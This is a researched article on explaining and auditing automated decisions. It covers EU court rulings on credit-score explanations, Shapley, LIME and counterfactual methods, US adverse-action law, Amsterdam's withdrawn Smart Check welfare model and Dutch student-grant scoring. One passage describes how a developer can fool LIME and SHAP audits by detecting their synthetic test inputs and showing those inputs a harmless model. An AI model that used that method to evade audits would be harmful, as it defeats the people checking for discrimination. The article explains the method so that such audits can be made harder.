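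Members' own statements about their ethnicity get extra protection, because LinkedIn randomly changes some of them before use. With six categories, it keeps the true answer with a probability of:

e^ε / (e^ε + 5)

If ε were 2, about 60% of the answers would be unchanged. No single record would be reliable evidence of anyone's ethnicity, but LinkedIn could still use the answers in aggregate.

A chatbot provider could adapt this system if it had a score for each conversation, such as a grading model's rating of the answer. The adapted system would detect differences linked to dialect or subject, which the test with changed names misses. But it could not show what caused them, because different groups may ask different questions. The provider could use the encrypted totals to find which groups get worse answers, then replay conversations under other names to see whether the name is the reason.

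## Credit refusals: explaining an automated decision to the person affected

Someone refused credit needs to understand the reasons well enough to spot a mistake and challenge it. European law gives people a right to an explanation when a machine made the decision. An Austrian dispute over a mobile phone contract has done the most to define that right. The customer in that case still had no proper explanation more than five years after a court first ruled in her favour.

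### A phone contract for €10 a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), concerns a customer known as CK. A mobile phone operator refused CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found CK's credit standing too low.

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 22 forbids decisions that significantly affect someone and are based solely on automated processing, unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person consents. Article 15 entitles anyone subject to such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

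Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to provide that information. The agency had told CK her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her more. In October 2019 the court ruled that what the agency had told her was not enough. The agency still added nothing, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had met its obligation.

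CK challenged the city's decision in another court, which appointed an expert. The expert wanted the agency to disclose the data it had used, its formula, CK's value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers.

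The court had reason to want a check, because the information the agency had sent CK suggested that her credit standing was very good, while the agency had actually judged that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month.

### Why a credit agency owes an explanation

In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, keep or end a contract, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox. The Court rejected the argument that a credit agency decides nothing because the phone company or bank makes the final choice. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, by the commentator Hubrig (2026), describes how, before the ruling, a bank could refer a rejected customer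 to SCHUFA, and SCHUFA could refer the customer back to the bank. The Court had paused CK's case until it decided the SCHUFA case.

In February 2025 the Court ruled on CK's questions. The agency must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, concisely and in a form she can understand, even if its method is complicated. A mathematical formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough, because an ordinary person could not follow either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result. CK was also entitled to see her actual profile and to learn why it differed from the result the agency had sent her.

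The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation has to be faithful, but CK cannot easily test whether it is. She can check the data about herself, but she would need the formula or other people's scores to check how the agency weighted them.

The ruling on trade secrets partly fills this gap. An agency that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much CK may see. The Court held that EU law does not allow Austria's rule generally denying access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, because the regulator or court must weigh the interests in each case. A judge could therefore examine the formula and a year of scores without showing them to CK. This protects her only if she brings a case and the judge has expert help.

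### What followed in Austria and Germany

Austria's data protection authority, the DSB, wrote to the financial services trade body about the ruling (DSB's *Mitteilung der Datenschutzbehörde* (2025)). In DSB (2025), a decision on a complaint, it ordered an explanation for a man who had tried to change his energy supplier through an agent. The agent had received two emails within a minute, one welcoming the man as a new customer and the other refusing him on credit grounds. An Austrian court also ruled against a credit agency that had denied making automated decisions, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*. But the case law is not settled. In VwGH (2026), Austria's highest administrative court annulled a lower court's November 2025 judgment in another dispute over access to personal data.

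The legal scholar Janal (2026) complained in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* that Germany's civil courts had mostly kept their old position and found new arguments for it. In October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice decided four cases about SCHUFA scores. According to Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, one claimant had received a table of the scores that SCHUFA had sent out about him over a year. In the scores sent to the same bank, his estimated chance of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%. SCHUFA had rated each type of data, such as past defaults or length of credit history, on a scale of plus and minus signs, but it had not explained why the scores varied.

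SCHUFA won the appeals, and an appeal court in Dresden must rehear the cases. But the reasons for the ruling favour the claimants on several points. If a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it reaches the rating for each type of data, how it weighs the types against each other, and why scores differ widely. It cannot refuse to explain simply by calling its method a trade secret. But the claimants have no right to be told how scientifically sound the method is.

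The judges also made it easier to prove that a score was decisive. A claimant need only show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision at about the same time. SCHUFA must then show that the score was not the main reason. Six regional appeal courts had required more proof (Rijo, 2026, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*).

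Hubrig objects that people get the full explanation only after a refusal has harmed them. Someone about to look for a flat cannot find out beforehand how SCHUFA weighs their data. They can request the data and correct errors, but they won't know which entries matter most.

Two new sets of rules took effect on 20 November 2026. One is Germany's new provision on scoring, § 37a of its data protection act. It allows some automated decisions that the GDPR would otherwise forbid, according to *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026) by the Datenschutzkonferenz, the conference of the country's data protection authorities. In return, it restricts the data that scores may use. The banned data include age, sex, name, address and account movements, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026). Rijo notes that SCHUFA's data in 2023 included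 dates of birth, sex and sometimes addresses.

The other change applies to lenders throughout the EU. Under *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), a consumer can ask for a clear explanation of a credit assessment that "involves" automated processing, and for a review of the decision. The borrower therefore does not have to prove that a score was decisive. But the lender has to give the explanation, and it may know little about how a credit agency calculated the score.

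### Dividing a score between its causes

A lender or agency that is required to explain an automated decision must derive the explanation from its model. If the model is too complicated to interpret directly, the lender or agency usually applies a separate explanation method afterwards. Many of these methods use attribution, which divides the model's score among its inputs.

Suppose a lender scores people on monthly income and existing debts and accepts anyone with at least 60 points. A typical applicant earns €3,000, owes €5,000 and scores 80. The formula is:

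score = 80 − 10a − 15b − 15ab

Here a is the shortfall in income below €3,000, in thousands of euros, and b is the debt above €5,000, in units of €5,000. The last term makes debt count for more when income is low. One applicant earns €2,000 and owes €10,000, so a and b are both 1, the score is 40, and the lender refuses credit.

Shapley values, which come from a game theory method for sharing the proceeds of joint work, divide the 40 missing points between income and debts. The calculation starts with the typical applicant's data and replaces it with the real applicant's, one item at a time.

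| Data taken from the real applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Income | 70 |
| Debts | 65 |
| Income and debts | 40 |

Swapping in income first costs 10 points, but swapping it in after debts costs 25. The order is arbitrary, so the method takes the average:

income = ½ (70 − 80) + ½ (40 − 65) = −17.5

debts = ½ (65 − 80) + ½ (40 − 70) = −22.5

The two values add up to the full difference of −40. The lender would tell the applicant that debts were the main reason and income was the second.

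With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v is the score when only the inputs in a given set come from the real applicant. With 20 inputs there are more than 500,000 such sets, so software uses shortcuts. KernelSHAP tests a sample of combinations, while TreeSHAP uses the structure of models made of decision trees.

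Another common method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, scores them, and fits a simple formula to the results. For this applicant, the formula would add about 2.5 points for each extra €100 of income and about 0.6 for each €100 of debt paid off. Per euro, income matters about four times as much as debt, although the Shapley values put debts first. Both results are correct, because LIME estimates how the score responds to small changes, while Shapley values measure how much each factor contributed to the gap between this applicant's score and a reference score.

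### "With this income you would have been accepted"

In a counterfactual explanation, the lender tells applicants what would have changed the decision. With debts of €10,000, the example score is 65 − 25a. It reaches 60 when a is 0.2, so the lender could say, "With a monthly income of €2,800, you would have been accepted." This is close to what the Court of Justice suggested in CK's case. The explanation is short, needs no mathematics, and reveals little of the formula.

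But an applicant usually has more than one counterfactual. The same person would also have been accepted with debts of about €6,650, and a lender that mentions only income leaves out what may be the easier route. The statement also assumes that nothing else changes. In a model with more inputs, someone who moves to a better-paid job might lose points for having just started it. And the statement applies only to the model as it was on the day of the refusal. If the lender later raises the pass mark to 65, an applicant who comes back earning €2,800 will be refused again.

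### Different reasons for the same refusal

An attribution depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Suppose the lender uses people who only just pass, who on average earn €3,000 and owe €11,000, which gives a score of 62. The same calculation then gives different reasons for the refusal.

| Compared with | Income | Debts |
|---|---|---|
| The typical applicant | −17.5 | −22.5 |
| Someone who only just passes | −26.5 | +4.5 |

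Debts are the main reason for the refusal in the first comparison, but in the second they count in the applicant's favour and income is the only reason.

Real methods also give different results. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four standard datasets. They measured how similarly the methods ranked the inputs, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was below 0.5 even between methods widely treated as interchangeable.

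In *XALIGN* (2026), which uses a German credit dataset among others, TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME still sometimes disagreed about how important an input was, and even about whether it raised or lowered the score. *GRANITE* (2026) traces part of the disagreement to links between inputs. If people with low incomes also tend to have low debts, a method that changes each input separately will give different results from one that keeps the combinations realistic.

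*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that many of these disagreements do not show that a method has failed, because the methods calculate different quantities. This defence is fair, and the paper sets out checks for finding the cause of a disagreement. Both are less help to the refused applicant, who receives one list of reasons and does not know that another method would have produced a different one.

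Changing the model can also change the reasons given for a decision. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction about the same person, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of cases, the two models' three most important inputs differed. The disagreement was usually partial, since 92% of the pairs had at least one of the three in common, but it can still matter for fairness. If sex is among the top three inputs for one model but not the other, an audit will flag possible discrimination only if it uses the first model's explanations.

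### Explanations that hide discrimination

A lender can also design a model to make the explanation method produce misleading explanations. Slack and colleagues showed how in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). LIME and KernelSHAP test a model on artificial applicants, many with combinations of data that no real person would have. The researchers trained a detector to recognise these applicants, so that their system could use a discriminatory model for real people and a harmless one for the artificial ones. In tests on crime and credit data, the explanations often named an irrelevant input as the main factor when the decisions about real people depended on race or sex. In 2021 Slack and colleagues showed that a developer can also manipulate some methods of finding counterfactuals.

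The deception works because the detector can recognise the test cases. A regulator with access to the system could make this harder by resubmitting real applications with only the applicant's sex changed, as researchers do with names when testing language models, but an applicant cannot run this test.

Even an honest attribution may not show people what to change. Suppose a second lender gives the same four scores as the first, 80, 70, 65 and 40, but treats every income below €3,000 as if it were €2,000. Its Shapley values are identical, −17.5 for income and −22.5 for debts, because the calculation uses only those four scores and not the scores at incomes in between. Yet if the applicant's income rises to €2,800, the first lender will accept and the second will still refuse.

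Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). Their result covers any method that is complete, meaning the attributions add up to the whole difference in score, and linear, meaning the attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of each model's attributions. Shapley values have both properties. For sufficiently flexible models, such a method can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the score would respond to a change. Better software will not remove this limit. A lender that wants to tell applicants which changes would help should test those changes directly on the model, as a counterfactual does.

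### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that lenders and courts should avoid these problems by using models that people can read directly. If an explanation matched a complicated model perfectly, it could replace the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. With a readable model, the explanation is the calculation itself, so a court in CK's case could have checked the claim about "equal weighting" by looking at the weights.

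Rudin also argues that readable models are often just as accurate when the data consist of meaningful facts such as income and payment history. One of her examples predicts rearrest in Florida with three rules based on age, sex and previous offences, and is about as accurate as COMPAS. Anyone reading the rules can see that they treat young men differently from young women, and can object. In credit, Chen and colleagues (2018) entered a readable model in a competition run by FICO, the American credit-scoring company, and reported that it was as accurate as neural networks on the same data.

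The usual reply is that readable models can be less accurate, and there is evidence for that too. Lessmann and colleagues (2015) compared 41 methods on eight credit datasets and found that several predicted default significantly better than logistic regression, a readable method that was then the industry standard. A small gain in accuracy can be worth a lot to a lender with millions of customers, and a more accurate model may also wrongly refuse fewer people.

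The two sides' evidence conflicts less than it seems to, because logistic regression is only one kind of readable model and a more flexible one may recover some of the lost accuracy. The loss varies from one dataset to another, so a lender that keeps a model its staff can't read should have to show how much accuracy a readable one would lose. Outside lending, Amsterdam chose a readable model for its welfare applications.

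In spring 2026, SCHUFA also began introducing a twelve-criteria score that it presents as more transparent. Hubrig doubts that it is, and members of parliament argued in a question to the German government that people would still depend on assessments that are hard to follow (Bundestag, 2026). To understand a score, people need to know both the criteria and how many points each one is worth.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

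American lenders have had to explain credit refusals since long before machine learning was common. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons, either with the refusal or on request, whether a person or a model made the decision. Under its implementing regulation, the lender must give the principal reasons and cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low.

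| | GDPR | EU consumer credit directive | US credit law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Solely automated decisions, including decisive scores | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | Any refusal of credit |
| Explanation | How the system used the person's data | The assessment, including its logic and risks | The specific principal reasons |
| Next step | Human involvement and a chance to contest the decision | A review of the assessment and the decision | No general right to a new decision |

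(The EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation.)

The American duty applies more widely, but the explanation can be less detailed. The official commentary on the regulation lets a lender write "length of residence" without explaining that the period was too short. It also describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons for a refusal based on a score. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed. In the example above, the first comparison would put debts at the top of the notice, and the second would leave them out.

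The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued guidance on how this duty applies to AI. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that they must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. It also warned that a lender that uses an after-the-fact explanation method must be able to confirm that the results are accurate. CFPB (2023) added that lenders could not tick a reason on the bureau's sample form unless it accurately described why they had refused credit.

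The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. This did not end the duty to give reasons, which comes from the Act and the regulation and remains in force in 2026. The April 2026 rule on disparate impact dealt with a different part of the regulation. A lender that cannot say why its model refused someone is still breaking the law, but lenders no longer have official guidance on what counts as an accurate reason when the model is complex.

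### Whether explanations help the people who get them

The best evidence that information helps people correct errors concerns credit reports, the records agencies use to calculate credit scores. In a study that the Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress in 2012, 1,001 Americans checked their reports, and about 26% found at least one potentially important error. Disputing these errors led to corrections for 21% of all participants, score changes for 13%, and a better risk category for about 5%. This is a real benefit for a minority of people, but participants had expert help and saw the underlying data instead of an explanation of a refusal.

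There is much less evidence on whether an explanation leads to a new decision. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes several sceptical papers from that year. In one, three researchers in Germany argue that, for mathematical reasons, the most popular explanation methods cannot show whether a decision was wrong.

In the example, the Shapley values explain how the formula produced 40 points, but not whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. If the formula penalizes people with low incomes too heavily, the explanation will accurately show that penalty, and the applicant will have nothing to correct.

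When the lender's data are wrong, the reasons for a refusal are more useful to the applicant than a counterfactual. Suppose the applicant has paid off half of a €10,000 debt, but the lender's records still show the full amount. With the right figure, the score would be 70 and the lender would accept. An applicant who reads that debts were the main reason is likely to check the records and find the error, while one who reads only that a higher income would have helped may never check them. A refused applicant should therefore receive the reasons, the data used to calculate the score, and more than one counterfactual where several exist.

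Applicants who find an error also need someone to reconsider the decision, and the EU directive now requires lenders to do this on request. The share of reviews that end in a loan would be the most direct evidence of whether explanations work, but the article that creates the right to a review does not require lenders to publish this figure.

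## Amsterdam's welfare model: a bias correction that did not hold in live use

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applications city investigators should examine. The city picked a type of model that people can read, looked for bias and corrected some of what it found. When the city tried the model on live applications in 2023, the disparities reappeared in the opposite direction, and the city withdrew the model.

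### What Smart Check was for

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each application for welfare and passes suspicious ones to the city's investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home. An investigation may delay money that the applicant needs. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes joint reporting by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

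Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and hoped to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since recipients may have to repay benefits they received in error.

Officials had good reason to build the system openly. The national government had used an algorithm to profile parents who claimed childcare benefits, and over six years it wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam had also once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. When Lighthouse Reports asked for Smart Check's code and documents in January 2023, the city complied immediately, whereas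 the newsroom had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere.

### A score made of readable curves

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine. This kind of model learns a separate curve for each input, showing how many points each possible value adds or subtracts. It builds the curves from many small decision trees, each of which makes a slight correction to one input's curve. The points add up to a total, which the model converts into a risk score p between 0 and 1:

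ln(p / (1 − p)) = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Here c is a starting value, x₁ to x₁₅ are the inputs and f₁ to f₁₅ are their curves. Some versions add terms for pairs of inputs. If an application scored above 0.56, which corresponds to a total of about 0.24, the city sent it for investigation.

Suppose an applicant starts at −0.2, gains 0.5 for having several addresses on file and 0.4 for the amount of savings, and loses 0.3 for having received benefits before. The total of 0.4 converts to a score of 0.60, so the model flags the application. Without the points for addresses, the score would be about 0.48 and the model would not flag it. An official who tells the applicant about the effect of the addresses is giving a faithful explanation of the model's decision.

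The 15 inputs included assets, income, housing and earlier applications for benefits. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them such as postcodes. But a readable model can still treat groups unequally. Each curve may look reasonable even though the totals are higher for one nationality, for instance because its members tend to have more addresses on file. The city had to compare the results by nationality to detect this.

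### Reviews before the pilot

No one could lose their benefits because of a Smart Check flag alone. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the model, lists three human steps after a flag. One member of the enforcement staff checks whether the application is worth investigating, a second investigates it, and an employee of another department makes the decision. The city trained staff not to rely too heavily on the model and assessed its effects on privacy and human rights. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

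The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, first saw the plan in autumn 2021. Its criticism led the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age. In March 2022 the Participation Council nevertheless called for an end to the experiment, which it said affected citizens' fundamental rights. It wrote that the algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city carried on, and Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) later credited the Participation Council with "valuable input". Elected city councillors heard about the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start.

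### Four ways to count wrong flags

The city had to decide what would count as fair. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the first version of the model that show how much the choice matters. An application is "wrongly flagged" if the model flags it but staff find it did not need investigating.

| First version of the model | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Non-Dutch ÷ Dutch |
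|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | 1.53 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% | 1.29 |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 1.70 |
| Wrong flags, as a share of the group's flags | 39.6% | 33.3% | 0.84 |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse than Dutch applicants on the first three measures. The last measure showed the opposite, because flags against Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong.

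The city chose the second measure, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. The measure is also practical because staff need to check only the flagged applications, while calculating a false positive rate would also require knowing how many unflagged applications were in order.

But the false positive share can understate the risk of being flagged for people who do not need investigating. The figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants did not need investigating. If the city had equalised the false positive shares in these data, non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating would still have been about 1.3 times as likely as their Dutch counterparts to be flagged. The share and the risk would be closer in a normal intake, where most people in every group do not need investigating.

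### The first test

In May 2022, the city ran the first version of the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

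The city measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions in the same way, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly investigate Dutch applicants and women.

### Reweighting the training data

The model had learned from 3,400 past investigations. To reduce the disparity by nationality, the city used reweighting, which makes some training cases count for more than others. Among cases labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western nationalities. Among the remaining cases, it did the opposite.

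The standard formula for the weights is:

weight = number of cases expected if group and label were unrelated / actual number of cases

Suppose half of 1,000 past cases are labelled as worth investigating. If nationality and label were unrelated, half of the cases in each nationality group would have that label.

| Group and label | Actual cases | Expected cases | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 250 | 300 | 1.20 |
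| Western, not worth investigating | 350 | 300 | 0.86 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 250 | 200 | 0.80 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 150 | 200 | 1.33 |

Before weighting, 42% of Western cases and 63% of non-Western cases have the label. After weighting, 50% of each group does. A model trained on the weighted cases is less likely to add points for a trait just because it is more common among non-Western applicants. The city needs people's nationality to calculate the weights but not to score new applications, an advantage over setting a separate threshold for each group.

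The formula balances the labels in the training data but does not directly control how often the model wrongly flags each group, so the city had to test the result. In that test, the false positive share was almost the same for people with Western and non-Western nationalities. The model also appeared about 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved a closer look.

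Other disparities remained or grew. The city had corrected only for nationality, and the model still wrongly flagged men more often. Lighthouse Reports found that the disadvantage grew for full-time parents, whom the first version already wrongly flagged more often than other people. The gap in the share of flags that were wrong, the last of the four measures in the table, also widened. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed.

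Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also warned officials that a model could treat migrants fairly on average but still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Each further division leaves fewer people to test the model on.

### The live pilot

The pilot was the first time a flag could lead to a real investigation. It lasted about three months and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August 2023, while the city's register entry lists April to July.

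| | First version, tests | Reweighted version, tests | Reweighted version, pilot | Caseworkers, before the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Non-Dutch | Almost no difference | Dutch | Dutch |
| Sex more often wrongly flagged | Men | Men | Women | Women |

In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. It also sent more people for investigation, although the aim was to send fewer. It was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. If investigations increase and the same proportion find nothing, more people are investigated unnecessarily.

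The accounts differ on how closely the city could compare the model with caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so nobody could compare its biases with theirs over the same period. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed each application at the same time. The city's register entry describes a human check after the model labelled an application, which might explain the disagreement. Such a check does not show whom a caseworker would have chosen without the model.

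### Why the results changed

The number of flags is the easiest failure to explain. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy" because they came from people the city had already investigated. Caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applications. If half the training cases and 7% of new applications deserve investigation, and the two sets are otherwise alike, a score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 to 1 that a training case deserves investigation. For a new application with the same score, the odds fall to 1.27 × 0.07/0.93, or a chance of about 9%, so the city would be investigating people whose applications were very probably in order.

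Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low, since wrong flags had become much more common relative to missed cases. A higher threshold would have fixed this imbalance, but it might not have changed which groups the model wrongly flagged more often.

Several explanations for that reversal are plausible:

- The applicants may have changed. The test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022, partly during the pandemic, and the pilot took place in 2023. This would be a case of drift.
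- The training cases were never typical. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so the model had no examples of the applications they had let through. A correction that suited the investigated cases could be too strong or too weak for everyone else.
- The labels may have been biased. The city admitted that staff had to use their own judgement to decide what was worth investigating. If they had treated some groups more harshly, the model would have learned to do the same.
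- Some of the change may be chance. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. That is a 22% difference, but it amounts to 18 people, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the shares were 20% and 24.4%, chance would be a much less likely explanation.

Biased staff judgements could also have distorted the evaluation. A flag counted as wrong only if staff decided that the application did not need investigating. If they were quicker to see a problem in a non-Dutch person's application, they would record fewer wrong flags against non-Dutch people, regardless of how many flags were actually wrong. This would affect the figures for both the model and the caseworkers, and might help explain why both showed the same pattern in the end. It cannot be the whole explanation, because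 the test of the model's first version also relied on staff judgements and showed the opposite pattern.

The published results do not separate these causes. Running the version without reweighting on the pilot applications would help. If it also wrongly flagged more Dutch people, the applicants or the staff's judgements had probably changed, but if it still wrongly flagged more non-Dutch people, the reweighting had probably overcorrected. The comparison would need care, because staff had not investigated every application that the version without reweighting would have flagged. Lighthouse Reports also had to rely on totals that the city calculated, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

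Better labels would help more than another set of weights. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, explains that reweighting can sometimes compensate for a skewed sample if the data cover everyone well enough. But an organisation usually has to collect new data from randomly selected people. If the labels themselves are biased, the data don't show which ones are wrong, so equalising error rates may not help the people the bias harms. Weerts interviewed 14 data specialists in the Dutch public and semi-public sector, and none reported using corrections of this type.

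For this, Amsterdam would have had to investigate a random sample of applications, with clear instructions on what counts as a problem. But if only 7% deserve investigation, a random sample of 1,000 would subject about 930 people to an unnecessary check to find 70 useful cases. The city could reduce this burden by checking documents first, without home visits, but not eliminate it.

### The decision to stop

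The project team wanted to continue. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, suggested about another 12 months of testing and refinement, although he accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. But in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city's government, told the council he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

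Monitoring arguably worked. The city had chosen its measure of fairness in advance, had figures for its caseworkers as a comparison, and limited the trial to a few months. It stopped when the results were bad, despite years of work and promising earlier tests. The British police chiefs who lowered their face-search threshold in 2024 also knew about a disparity but chose to accept it.

However, the city told the journalists that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children, so it could not have detected the disadvantage to parents that Lighthouse Reports found. The pilot's two criteria were fairness and better detection, and a politician had to decide how much bias was too much. Agreeing on a numerical limit beforehand would have made that decision depend less on who held the post.

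Withdrawing a model protects future applicants from its mistakes, but it doesn't help people who have already been needlessly investigated. (Compensation for wrongful checks is part of the Dutch student grants case.) Withdrawal also brings back the process the model replaced. In Amsterdam, the city's own analysis had found that process biased against women and Dutch applicants, the same groups that fared worse in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called the withdrawal "a bit like no decision" for this reason.

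Even so, the pilot's results justified stopping. The model led to more investigations without finding problems at a noticeably better rate, so the city had no benefit to weigh against the bias. But the caseworkers' bias still needs attention. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a reply to the local audit office sent the month before the withdrawal, the city's executive agreed that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm, and promised that high-risk algorithms would need its approval. The city also said it would report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

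### The case against starting at all

A successful pilot would not have resolved the objections of the Participation Council and de Zwart. De Zwart questions whether a government may use data on some people's past behaviour to judge what others will do. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, makes a related argument about risk scores in general. He argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, the American reoffending score, people could still object to locking up defendants for crimes they might commit. Similarly, Smart Check could have wrongly flagged every group equally and still subjected too many people to intrusive checks.

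Narayanan also argues that many people harmed by automated decisions need explanations and appeals more than they need equal statistics. Smart Check's readable curves and human decision-makers partly met this need, but such protections may not persuade the people affected to accept these systems. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of benefit recipients, with Smart Check as an example, in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it.

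The objection that 3% is too little fraud to justify the checks also applies to the caseworkers' existing process. They already screened every application and sent people for investigations that mostly found nothing. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council, accepts this, and told the journalists that the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory. A model that halved the number of investigations could have answered part of the objection, and until the pilot the city had some reason to think Smart Check might do so.

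The critics have a stronger case about what else the city could have done. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. One of the specialists Weerts interviewed said that some groups face more checks because they more often submit incorrect details, and that clearer information could prevent this. The city could also have learned without a model, from the outcomes of its caseworkers' investigations, that they wrongly sent women for investigation more often than men.

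## Dutch student grants: finding and compensating the people affected

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a discriminatory selection method for 11 years, whereas Amsterdam withdrew its model after a trial of about three months. As a result, thousands of people had paid fines or handed back grants by the time the government stopped DUO's method in 2023. The government is now reversing all those decisions, including the ones against students who had broken the rules.

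### A score with three ingredients

Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a higher grant than those who live at home, and some claim it while still living with their parents. From 2012, DUO gave every recipient a risk score to help decide whose address to check. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report by a foundation that tests algorithms for bias, sets out the formula:

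risk score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃)

R₁ depends on the type of education. It is 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. R₂ is a number of points based on the combination of the student's age and the distance to the parents' address. Younger students and those living closer to their parents generally got more points. R₃ adjusts the points by comparing the student's current age with the ages at which the student left home and moved to the current address.

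If R₂ and R₃ add up to 100, a student at the lowest vocational level scores 120 and a university student scores 80. Distance from the parents had a larger effect. In 2014, students registered in their parents' postcode area, but at a different address, had 3.7 times the average score. Scores ran from 0 to 180, and DUO sorted them into five risk categories, with a sixth for students whose distance was unknown.

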